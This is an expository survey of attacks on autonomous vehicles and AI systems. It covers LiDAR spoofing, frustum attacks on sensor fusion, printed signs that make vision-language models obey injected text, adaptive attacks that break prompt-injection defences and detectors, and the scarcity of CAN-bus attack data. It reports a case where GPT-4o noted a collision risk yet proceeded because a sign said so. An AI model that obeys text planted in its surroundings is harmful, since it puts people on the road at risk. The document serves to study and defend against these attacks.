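Some LiDAR sensors now send pulses in pairs, vary the interval between them, and accept only echoes with the expected interval. Manufacturers introduced this "fingerprinting" to keep LiDARs from interfering with one another, but it also hinders attackers. A fast enough stream of false pulses will still contain some pairs with the right interval by chance. A longer code would be harder to match, but Sato and colleagues note that extra pulses mean more laser power, which may harm people's eyes, and that using power for authentication shortens the sensor's range.

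Nonaka and colleagues propose varying the relative strength of the two pulses as well. Their sensor accepts a pair only if

$$|\Delta\hat{t} - \Delta t| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat{r} - r| \le \epsilon$$

where Δ*t* is the interval it sent, *r* is the ratio of the two strengths, the hats mark the received values, and τ and ε are tolerances. The ratio survives the trip because both pulses take the same path and lose the same share of their strength. In a laboratory test with a pedestrian target 40 metres away, every measurement under attack failed without the check, and 73 percent succeeded with it. But the team applied the check afterwards, to data recorded in two separate scans, and the chip has yet to do it live. An attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses would presumably pass on the correct ratio too, and Nonaka and colleagues say that such attacks need other defences.

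A removal attack is easier to detect than to undo. Sato and colleagues expect the random pattern of points to be easy to spot, whereas *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes attack points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud. Both can be true, because the cloud as a whole can look wrong even though no test on it can identify which points to keep. A car that detects the attack still doesn't know whether the van is there, and Sato and colleagues suggest that it slow down.

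Laser light is no longer the only known way to attack a LiDAR sensor. A team at Zhejiang University investigated using electromagnetic interference to manipulate the sensor's output, according to the abstract of its PhantomLiDAR paper in Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025* (2025). *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) examines malware already inside the sensor that a modulated signal can activate from a distance. Fingerprinting the laser pulses may not stop malware that can alter the readings after the fingerprints are checked.

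### When two sensors agree

Sensor fusion ought to catch many of these attacks, since an attacker who controls one sensor must still explain the others. There are two broad ways to do it. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data, for instance by projecting every LiDAR point onto the camera image, and one model then looks for objects in the combination. Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor and merges the results. A late-fusion system might project the LiDAR's box *A* onto the camera image and accept a match with the camera's box *B* only if the two overlap enough:

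$$\frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)} > \tau$$

If the laser creates a ghost object in an empty lane, the camera has no box there, so the overlap is zero and the system can drop the ghost.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that combining camera and LiDAR data mostly works against simple spoofing. Three widely used fusion algorithms accepted the fake object as real in fewer than about 5 percent of cases. A fourth, EPNET, was vulnerable, but nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack.

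The protection from sensor fusion depends on the rule for resolving disagreements between sensors. If an object counts only when both sensors detect it, an attacker must fool both to create a false object but only one to hide a real object. If a detection from either sensor is enough, hiding a real object requires fooling both, but a false object in one sensor will trigger the brakes. The same happens if the system favours one sensor and the false object appears in that sensor. The review *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces LiDAR spoofing to false detections, planning errors and braking, in a chain that includes a step where LiDAR dominates the fusion.

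Hallyburton and colleagues then found a way to keep the sensors in agreement while attacking only the LiDAR. A single camera measures direction but not distance. A point *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead appears *fX*/*Z* pixels from the centre of the image, where *f* depends on the lens. With *f* = 1,000, the right edge of a van, one metre to the side and 50 metres ahead, appears at 20 pixels. So does a point half a metre to the side and 25 metres ahead. A cluster of false LiDAR points at 25 metres, in line with the real van, therefore falls inside the camera's box for the van. The camera detects a van, the LiDAR detects an object in the same direction, and the overlap test passes. The attack works within a pyramid extending from the camera through the outline of the van. A pyramid with its tip cut off is called a frustum, hence the name "frustum attack".

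The team simulated more than 75 million such attacks on KITTI, a set of recorded road scenes, using seven detection algorithms. In one example, a real car 25 metres away had 238 LiDAR points, and adding 20 random points seven metres behind it moved the detected car to the false location. With every algorithm, nearly 100 percent of cars between 15 and 40 metres away were open to a false detection. That figure counts a car as vulnerable if any combination of distance and number of points works, which favours the attacker. Defences against spoofing also did badly. On the four fusion algorithms, a defence that rejects objects when too many laser points pass through them missed over 99 percent of the attacks. Another, which examines the "shadow" behind an object, missed 58 to 91 percent and wrongly rejected most genuine objects.

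A false detection in a single frame may not matter much, because the car tracks objects over time and ignores sudden jumps. The team therefore moved the false points gradually. In a simulated highway scene, five false clusters over one second made the car in front appear to accelerate away, although it was keeping the same distance. Cruise control would then speed up towards it. Apollo, the eighth algorithm, braked hard in a simulation for an object that did not exist.

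In that study's physical tests, the spoofing device and the victim both stood still, and Hallyburton and colleagues acknowledge that aiming at a moving victim was unsolved. Sato and colleagues have since shown that a device can aim at a moving car, though they did not combine this with a frustum attack. The claim by Hallyburton and colleagues that fusion is far from sufficient as a defence therefore rests partly on other people's work. Radar could also make the frustum attack harder, because it measures distance independently and the real van would still be at 50 metres.

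### Forty-eight studies and an incomplete list

Most research covers attacks on single sensors. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on vehicle perception, published between 2019 and 2025. It classifies 41 as attacks on raw sensor input, 7 as attacks on later processing and 6 as attacks on fusion, with some studies in more than one group. Elsewhere it counts 7 papers that attack fusion systems, several of which manipulate only one sensor. Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests, and fewer cover varied weather.

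The review sorts the attacks into 20 methods and warns that the list is incomplete, because it covers only what those 48 papers studied. It predicts new methods, especially for radar and for coordinated attacks on several sensors. It also notes that papers demonstrating an attack on one sensor often recommend adding fusion without testing whether fusion would stop that attack.

Khan, Islam and Hasan then tried their own coordinated attack, in which an infrared pattern makes the camera register a pedestrian at the same place as a cluster of false LiDAR points. They carried it out only digitally, by pasting pedestrian images into recorded scenes and adding matching points. This tests whether fusion would accept such inputs, but provides little evidence about whether a person could produce them on a road. They note that camera filters block much infrared light, sunlight and dust weaken a projected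 pattern, and LiDAR spoofing needs precise timing.

A second camera could provide the distance that a single camera can't measure, which would give a check on the frustum attack. Two cameras a known distance *B* apart record the same point at slightly different positions in their images. If the difference is *s* pixels, the point is *fB*/*s* metres away. With *f* = 1,000 and cameras half a metre apart, the van at 50 metres gives a difference of 10 pixels. But the software has to find the same point in both images, which is difficult if the van's doors have identical stripes. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels and the software matches one stripe with its neighbour, the difference can become 20 pixels, which makes the van appear to be 25 metres away.

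*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, a University of Florida press release from September 2026, reports that repeated patterns misled depth estimates across multiple sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, an autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of the car too close, by enough to trigger braking. The release gives no success rates. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, emphasises that ordinary fences can cause the same error, so it is a safety problem even without an attacker. Her team changed the software and models to address the matching error itself, rather than adding more striped examples to the training data, and tested the changes in simulation and on a real vehicle.

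### Signs that a model obeys

Attackers have long tried to make cars misread signs. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) collects some examples. In one, sunlight reflected from a round mirror onto a 30 km/h sign caused a classifier to read it as 80. In another, patches that looked harmless by day reflected headlights at night and caused the sign to be misread. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can also read a sign correctly and treat its text as an order.

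Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested how reliably somebody could exploit this with a printed sign. They assumed an attacker who can query the model and knows its instructions but not its internal workings. A language model first proposes short phrases, and the team tests which ones change the target model's answer. An optimiser then chooses a phrase together with the colours of the letters and background. It looks for the sign π that works on as many images as possible:

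$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(p,\, g(I_i; \pi)) = y_i\right]$$

Here *I<sub>i</sub>* is one of *n* images, *g* adds the sign to it, *p* is the model's normal instruction, *f* gives the model's answer and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the answer the attacker wants. The term in brackets is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The attacker optimises over many images because they can't know exactly which frame the camera will capture. Signs designed for a single landing scene with GPT-4o worked 84 percent of the time on that scene but only 48 percent on new ones.

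The team used two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 8B. One task was to choose a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing. Another used DriveLM, a method that has a model answer a chain of questions about a road scene before choosing an action. In the third, CloudTrack, a drone had to find a particular police car. The first three rows below use images that the team did not use to design the signs. All the figures are the share of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

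| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, simulated images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving, recorded road images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a police car, simulated images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

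On the images that the team had used to design the signs, GPT-4o's rates were almost the same, at 72.8 percent for landing and 81.8 percent for driving. On the driving task, InternVL gave the dangerous answer a third of the time with no sign present, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes without a sign but was much easier to hijack, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text.

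The wording mattered most. On the landing task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours succeeded 6 percent of the time, good phrases in plain colours 26 percent, and the full method 73 percent. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so passers-by might not understand a sign that changes what the car does.

Only the robot car test used printed signs and a real camera. The team placed a second robot in the car's path, photographed the scene from the car's camera under different lighting and from different positions, and recorded the model's command for each photograph, so the percentages measure commands, not collisions. The driving task used recorded images of real roads, and the car police search used a simulator. The drone landing was also run as a complete simulated flight, in which the drone chose the safe roof every time without a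 sign, but a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted it to the dangerous one in 92 percent of runs. Nobody flew a real drone or attacked a full-size car. Both models are now old, and neither was specially trained for driving, so these rates can't be applied to a model like Alpamayo.

In one robot test, GPT-4o identified the sign and noted in its written reasoning that moving forward could cause a collision. It still gave the command to proceed, explaining that the sign suggested it was safe. A monitor that compared the stated danger with the chosen action could catch a case like this, if the attack left both in the text.

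Burbano and colleagues doubt the obvious defences. A household robot could accept instructions only from the people who live there, but a car on a public street has no fixed group of people to obey. A car that ignored all text would miss a road worker's handwritten sign. Burbano and colleagues argue that the machine has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation, which is much harder than filtering words.

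### Ordinary software flaws

Attackers can also exploit software flaws instead of using lasers or carefully worded signs. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including its G1 humanoid. The robots receive the name and password of a Wi-Fi network over Bluetooth. Because the software did not check these entries properly, anyone within Bluetooth range could enter commands in place of a network name, and the robot would run them with full control of the machine. An infected robot could then attack others nearby.

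Counting entry points works well for a flaw like this. Manadhata's metric would give the highest possible ratio, 5/1, to a Bluetooth method that runs with full privilege and in effect needs no login. But the flaw has the same cause as the attacks on sensors and signs. The designers treated the network name as information, just as others treated an echo as a measurement, agreement between two sensors as confirmation, and a sign as part of the scenery. A programmer can fix the Bluetooth flaw with one rule, that the robot must never execute a network name. No equivalent rule exists for signs, because the car has to obey a road worker's sign and ignore an attacker's.

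## What attack tests reveal about the attacks not yet found

Suppose the maker of the example car prints one of the signs that Burbano and colleagues designed and drives past it 100 times, and the car ignores it every time. The maker now knows that this sign doesn't work on this car, but another sign might, because somebody who learned how the car handles text could design a sign to exploit it.

To make an adversarial example, an attacker changes an image so that the model gives a wrong answer. Let *r*\* be the size of the smallest change that works. An attack that succeeds with a change of size *a* proves that *r*\* is at most *a*, and a certificate of radius *r* proves that *r*\* is at least *r*. A failed attack proves nothing about *r*\*, because a better search might have succeeded. Most defences have no certificate, so the evidence for them consists of failed attacks, and its strength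 depends on how thorough those attacks were.

### Defences that fell to attacks designed for them

An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence. The need for such attacks became clear in image recognition. The usual search for an adversarial example follows the gradient, which measures how the model's scores would change if each colour value rose or fell slightly. Suppose a defender rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the model. Raising a value from 100 to 101 then changes nothing, because both round to 96. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the search stalls and the defence looks strong. But adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can often find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there.

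Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this effect in a 2018 paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They found it in seven of nine recent defences, and broke six of those completely and one partially. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen more defences, although the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI agents break such defences, still lists obfuscation and the closely related gradient masking as the most common reasons for mistaken claims of robustness.

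According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), testing then got worse when attention moved to language models. Many defenders were measuring their work against fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model break its designer's rules. In a prompt injection, somebody else hides instructions in material the model reads, and a hostile road sign attacks a car in a similar way.

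Their attacks all follow the same loop. A program or a person writes some texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best texts to write the next batch. The team ran this loop with gradients, reinforcement learning (which trained a language model to write better attacks), evolutionary search, and a contest of more than 500 people. They then chose the method that seemed most promising for each defence.

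Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and instructs the model to focus on it. About 1 percent of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against it, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, adapting the attacks raised the success rate from 2 to 96 percent. Four of the defences put a separate learned detector beside the model, much like an intrusion detector in a car. Attacks still succeeded 71 percent of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant of these four.

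Another defence, MELON, depends partly on secrecy. It runs the model a second time with a different, hidden task and raises an alarm if both runs produce the same actions. The automated search beat it 76 percent of the time without knowing about the second run and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of the defence, so secrecy lowered the search's success rate by about 19 percentage points. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69 percent of the time, and the human contestants together succeeded every time.

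These rates are for attacks by a determined expert. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets, and in the detector tests they let the attacker see the detector's confidence score. They still think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. They object to testing defences on a fixed set of attacks, because real attackers will always try things that aren't in it. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) had already reported a similar result, breaking all eight of the AI agent defences it tested.

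The main response has been to move the defence out of the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tests Progent, which uses ordinary code to check each action the model requests against a set of rules, whatever the model has read. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack written by hand to get around the rules succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. Knowing the defence should help an attacker, so the handwritten attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the standard ones. Narisetty and colleagues call the test one small data point, on a weak model with a single attack template, and say that a stronger, optimised attack remains to be tried.

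*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reported a similar result on a larger scale, after testing nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from a program that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while code that checked the model's replies before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can check for a known secret fairly easily, but a car has no equally simple way to check whether a sign is genuine.

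A passed test also becomes less reassuring as attackers improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used AI models as attackers, the strongest being Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and found that the defending models' resistance fell as the attacker got stronger.

### When a test overstates the danger

Tests can also err in the other direction, particularly when researchers attack one component and draw conclusions about the whole car. Traffic signs are an example. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) used altered speed-limit signs to fool one production car's sign recognition in drive-by trials. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how widely such attacks work on cars sold to the public.

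The team borrowed or rented four recent car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE) that use stickers to hide a sign from a camera. The attacks were black-box because the carmakers don't publish their software, so the team designed the stickers against two public AI models and tested whether they also worked on the cars.

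One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two public models, there were 30 combinations. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in sunshine. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. The other two combinations worked in all three runs, and both hid stop signs from the same car, the one that could recognise both types of sign. Published rates were a poor guide to which attack would work. One success came from RP₂, whose paper reported a transfer rate of 18.9 percent, whereas FTE, with 89.8 percent, didn't fool any of the cars.

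Part of the explanation may be that cars store the signs they detect. The team parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign every time. Ordinary object tracking drops a hidden object after about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign and its position until they had passed it.

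To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, the attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, since one detection is enough to store it. To create a false sign, the attack must succeed only once. If there are *n* such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*, then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = p^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{false sign accepted}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

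With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 10, the sign stays hidden with probability 0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1 percent. A false sign gets through with probability 1 − 1/1,024, or about 99.9 percent. A researcher who reported the share of frames in which each attack worked would give 50 percent for both. Wang and colleagues consider two to five moments realistic at normal driving speeds. With five moments, the sign stays hidden with a probability of about 3 percent, and a false sign gets through with a probability of about 97 percent.

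Both formulas assume that the outcomes at different moments are independent, meaning that success at one moment doesn't change the chance of success at the next. That is doubtful, because the sticker, the light and the model hardly change from one second to the next. If the outcomes were always the same, both probabilities would be 50 percent however many moments there were. The true probabilities are probably between 50 percent and the formulas' results. Narisetty and colleagues quote figures for an older language model, Claude Opus 4.5, that give an idea of the possible error. Prompt injections succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. Independent attempts would give 38 percent with ten, which is close, but 99 percent with a hundred.

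The full formulas in Wang's study allow the success rate to vary with distance. They calculate the number of moments as *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time it needs to store a detection. The team printed the three attacks, tested them outdoors against public models, and applied the formulas for typical speeds. "Known" means the attacker had designed the sticker for the model under test.

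| Attack | Frames with the sign hidden, known model | Sign hidden all the way, known model | Frames with the sign hidden, unknown models | Sign hidden all the way, unknown models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP₂ scores higher against unknown models than against the one it was made for because the score multiplies its success rates across distances. On the known model, it hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10 percent of the time between 5 and 10 metres, which greatly lowers the product. Its success against the unknown models was lower on average but more even.

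But the memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance. The one car without it also withstood all six attacks the team tried on it, and the car that failed had a memory for stop signs. Wang and colleagues present the memory only as one potential major factor.

The 6.67 percent also doesn't measure how safe the cars are. The road tests covered only attacks that hide a sign, which the formulas show are harder than attacks that create a false one. The team calculated that SIB would succeed against unknown models 64.2 percent of the time when creating a false stop sign, but 12.4 percent when hiding one. The low speed also helped the cars, because a sign that comes into range at 40 metres stays in view for about 18 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 at 25 mph. The stickers also weren't adjusted in response to how these cars reacted, whereas an attacker could rent the same model and keep adjusting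 a sticker until it worked. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that published stickers will fool most cars, but it is much weaker evidence about what an attacker could do by working on one car for a month.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted all the sales of five brands, which assumes that every car of a brand behaves like the one they tested.

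### Estimating the failures nobody has met

Testers can sometimes estimate how much they have missed. The method comes from wartime codebreaking. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher, devised estimators for the probability of an event that has never occurred before, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains. The Good-Turing estimate is

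$$\hat{U} = \frac{s}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of trials and *s* is the number of kinds of event that turned up exactly once.

Suppose the carmaker runs 1,000 random drives in a simulator and sorts the failures into kinds, such as "missed a van in low sun". If 12 kinds turn up exactly once, the estimated chance that the next drive will produce a new kind of failure is 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent. This works because each of those 12 failures would have been new to somebody who had seen only the other 999 drives, and no other failure would have been. The next drive should produce a new kind of failure about as often.

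The estimate runs slightly high on average because it describes the situation after *n* − 1 trials. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 tests, the average estimate was 29.3 percent and the true figure was 27.7 percent. The estimate is the "conservative upper bound" they call it only on average. It was at least as high as the true figure in only 53 percent of individual simulations of that size, so a manager with one set of results shouldn't treat 1.2 percent as a ceiling.

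Testers also tend to check the number as they go and stop when it looks good, which favours lucky streaks. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, address both problems with a method that gives an upper limit that holds with a chosen probability, however often the tester checks it.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the estimate into software testing by applying it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program and checks for crashes. It treats each path that an input takes through the code the way an ecologist treats a species. In one example, a fuzzer tested an image-reading library for 12 hours and tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash. Exactly 447 paths had turned up only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was 447/63,600,000,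 or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. Any crash on an unexplored path would count as a new path, so the chance that the next input reveals such a crash can't be higher than the chance that it reveals a new path.

The result depends on where the inputs come from. Böhme notes that his claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Many fuzzers also adapt during testing by making more inputs like the ones that found something. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates then fall far below the true risk, so an engineer might have to test orders of magnitude longer than they suggest. When inputs are drawn independently from an unchanging source, the estimates are usually too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, report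 that testers using the Good-Turing estimate would waste seven times as much time before deciding to stop as those using the improved version.

The 1.2 percent is the total probability, under the carmaker's simulator, of all the kinds of failure that nobody has yet seen. An attacker doesn't choose situations at random, so the simulator's frequencies don't describe what the car will meet when someone attacks it. Suppose one of these kinds of failure occurs in one random drive in a million, when a van's back doors happen to carry a certain pattern. It adds practically nothing to the 1.2 percent, but somebody who discovers the pattern can paint it on a van and cause the failure on nearly every drive past it.

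Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where frequencies change in a known way, but an attacker's choices are unknown in advance and depend on the defence. A carmaker could instead apply the estimate to human testers by counting the kinds of attack that only one tester found. That would give some idea of what the next tester from the same pool might add, but not of what someone with more skill or a new idea might find.

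### What lists of known attacks leave out

Because no estimate covers an attacker's choices, defenders also work from lists. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life they target and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. Its categories give engineers shared terms and, like the twelve attack surfaces in Liu and colleagues' survey, can expose a gap in the defences, but they give little help in predicting a particular attack. For example, "evasion" covers all inputs altered to fool a finished model, so it includes stickers on signs but doesn't identify which stickers would work.

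ATLAS, a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists the techniques that attackers use against AI systems and includes case studies of incidents and demonstrations, so a tester can pick an entry and try it. But a technique gets into the catalogue only after somebody has reported it, so a test suite made from ATLAS alone would be a fixed list of the sort that Nasr and colleagues warn against.

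Under ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for road vehicle cybersecurity, engineers begin a threat analysis by identifying what needs protecting, such as the integrity of the brake request, and the harm that would result from losing it. They then describe how somebody could cause that loss, perhaps by reaching the CAN bus through the cellular connection, and rate the severity of the harm and the feasibility of the attack. They combine the two ratings into a risk value, which determines whether they change the design, add a defence or accept the risk.

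This procedure can include attacks that nobody has carried out, since analysts can think of "somebody hides the van from the LiDAR" by asking what could go wrong. Its weak point is the feasibility rating, which can depend on the time, expertise and equipment an attacker would need. A reasonable analyst could have rated a LiDAR attack on a car at 60 km/h as very difficult before Sato and colleagues showed otherwise. Under the standard, manufacturers should also keep monitoring for new weaknesses, so they can correct such a rating, but only after somebody has published or used the new attack.

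ISO 21448 covers harm that cars cause when nothing has broken and nobody has attacked them, for instance when the perception model misreads an unusual scene. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and aims to shrink the group that is both hazardous and unknown. In the process that *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes, developers test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, evaluate the remaining risk, and keep monitoring after the car is on the road. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the size of a group is the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose.

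According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard asks developers to show that the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is "sufficiently small", and suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. Good and Turing estimated a similar quantity, and their kind of estimate suits random driving much better than attacks. But *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown scenarios may cost too much if most of the risk comes from very many rare ones.

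Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazardous scenario, each occurring once in 100 million kilometres. Together they occur once every 10,000 kilometres. In 10 million kilometres of testing, the developers would meet about 1,000 hazards of about 950 different kinds. Fixing all 950 would remove less than a tenth of the risk. The developers could at least tell that most kinds were still missing, because about 905 kinds would have turned up exactly once, and from this the Good-Turing method estimates that roughly nine in ten of the next hazards will be new.

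ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to ISO/SAE 21434, but the same physical effect can fall under both. For example, the repeated patterns that the University of Florida team studied can come from a fence or a projector. A developer can work out how often fences will cause the error by counting how often cars pass them. This method doesn't work for projectors, because an attacker can set one up wherever sudden braking would do the most damage.

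## Why examples of real attacks are scarce

A carmaker can record as much ordinary driving as it is willing to pay for, but it can record an attack only if somebody carries one out. How much this shortage matters depends on what data a detector needs for training.

### What each kind of detector needs

A classifier needs the most attack data. It learns from traffic in which each message is labeled "normal" or "attack", and it needs enough examples of each kind of attack. If all the forged messages in its training data arrive too soon after the genuine ones, it will probably learn to detect forgeries by that timing and miss a masquerade attack, which keeps the normal timing.

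An anomaly detector trains on normal traffic alone, but engineers still need examples of attacks to measure its detection rate. Normal traffic is enough to set the false-alarm rate. An engineer can score a million normal messages and choose a threshold that only 100 of them exceed. That gives a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, or one false alarm every ten seconds on a bus carrying 1,000 messages a second. Without an example of the forged brake request, however, the engineer can't tell whether it would score above or below that threshold.

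Koltai and colleagues ran into this dependence when they compared five detectors. They trained all five on normal traffic only. For those that produce a score, they then picked the threshold with the highest F1, a common measure of detection quality:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of attacks flagged, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of attacks missed. The decision tree that Hossain and Moriano tested flagged 13,231 attacks, raised 941 false alarms and missed 1,668 attacks, which gives an F1 of 0.91. Their neural network scored 0.84. *TP* and *FN* both count attacks, so a carmaker can't choose a threshold this way for an attack it has never recorded. Testing any detector also requires examples of attacks, because the detection rate is the share of attacks it flags.

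### Why researchers don't just record more attacks

Some attacks on a car's network are easy to record because anyone can plug a laptop into the diagnostic port of most cars and use free software to read the traffic and send messages. In *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research*, Verma, Iannacone and colleagues (2020) explain why the available data is limited to such attacks. The team worked mainly at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with its own vehicle test stand.

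Examples are scarce mainly because the more advanced attacks take skill. Flooding the bus with random messages takes almost no knowledge of the car, whereas a masquerade attack requires control over two parts of the network at once. In two well-known demonstrations, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek attacked a Toyota Prius and a Jeep Cherokee. They made the Prius brake by sending many false collision-prevention messages while the genuine ones continued. The same approach failed on the Jeep because its brake system responded to the conflicting messages by switching collision prevention off, so they had to silence the genuine sender first. Verma and colleagues admit that even simple forgeries can backfire. A control unit that causes too many transmission errors has to disconnect itself from the bus, and the team's own attacking device did so many times.

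Secret message formats add to the work, because an attacker or researcher who wants to forge a particular speed has to know which bits carry it. *A Comprehensive Guide to CAN IDS Data*, the published version of the Oak Ridge paper, divides this into four tasks: finding where each quantity begins and ends in the message, determining its byte order, working out how the bits encode a number, and matching that number to a physical quantity and its units. Of the ten research projects it lists, only the Oak Ridge team's handles all four in full. Manufacturers also vary their formats between models, so much of the work has to be repeated for each one.

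A realistic attack can also hurt people, ruin the car or permanently disable a control unit. In one of the Oak Ridge attacks, the car accelerated to a fixed speed and held it whatever the driver did with the accelerator pedal. Braking worked normally, but the car sped up again once the driver released the brake. The team could study this safely because the car stood on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. Most researchers can't afford a dynamometer or a private track.

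Legal risks also limit what researchers publish. Manufacturers regard their message formats as intellectual property, and researchers who find a new flaw may have to report it and wait before publishing. Verma and colleagues mention that a badly handled release could lead to lawsuits. They reported the acceleration flaw to the manufacturer, left the exploit out of the data and did not name the car. To keep the car's model secret, they also scrambled the identifiers so that the order of priority is lost, removed diagnostic messages, and replaced the rarest messages with a filler. A detector that relies on any of this information can't learn from the published data.

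Together these obstacles determine which attacks researchers study. Koltai and colleagues cite a review by Al-Jarrah, Maple and colleagues of 42 detection approaches, of which about 36 (86 percent) addressed fabrication attacks and three (7 percent) addressed masquerade attacks. In a more recent survey, *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) sorted published attacks into 18 types, examined 53 detectors, and also concluded that the detectors concentrate on particular categories. The 7 percent figure is out of date, since Koltai and colleagues note that much current work targets masquerade attacks, but the recordings have changed more slowly than the research.

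### Recorded, edited and synthetic attacks

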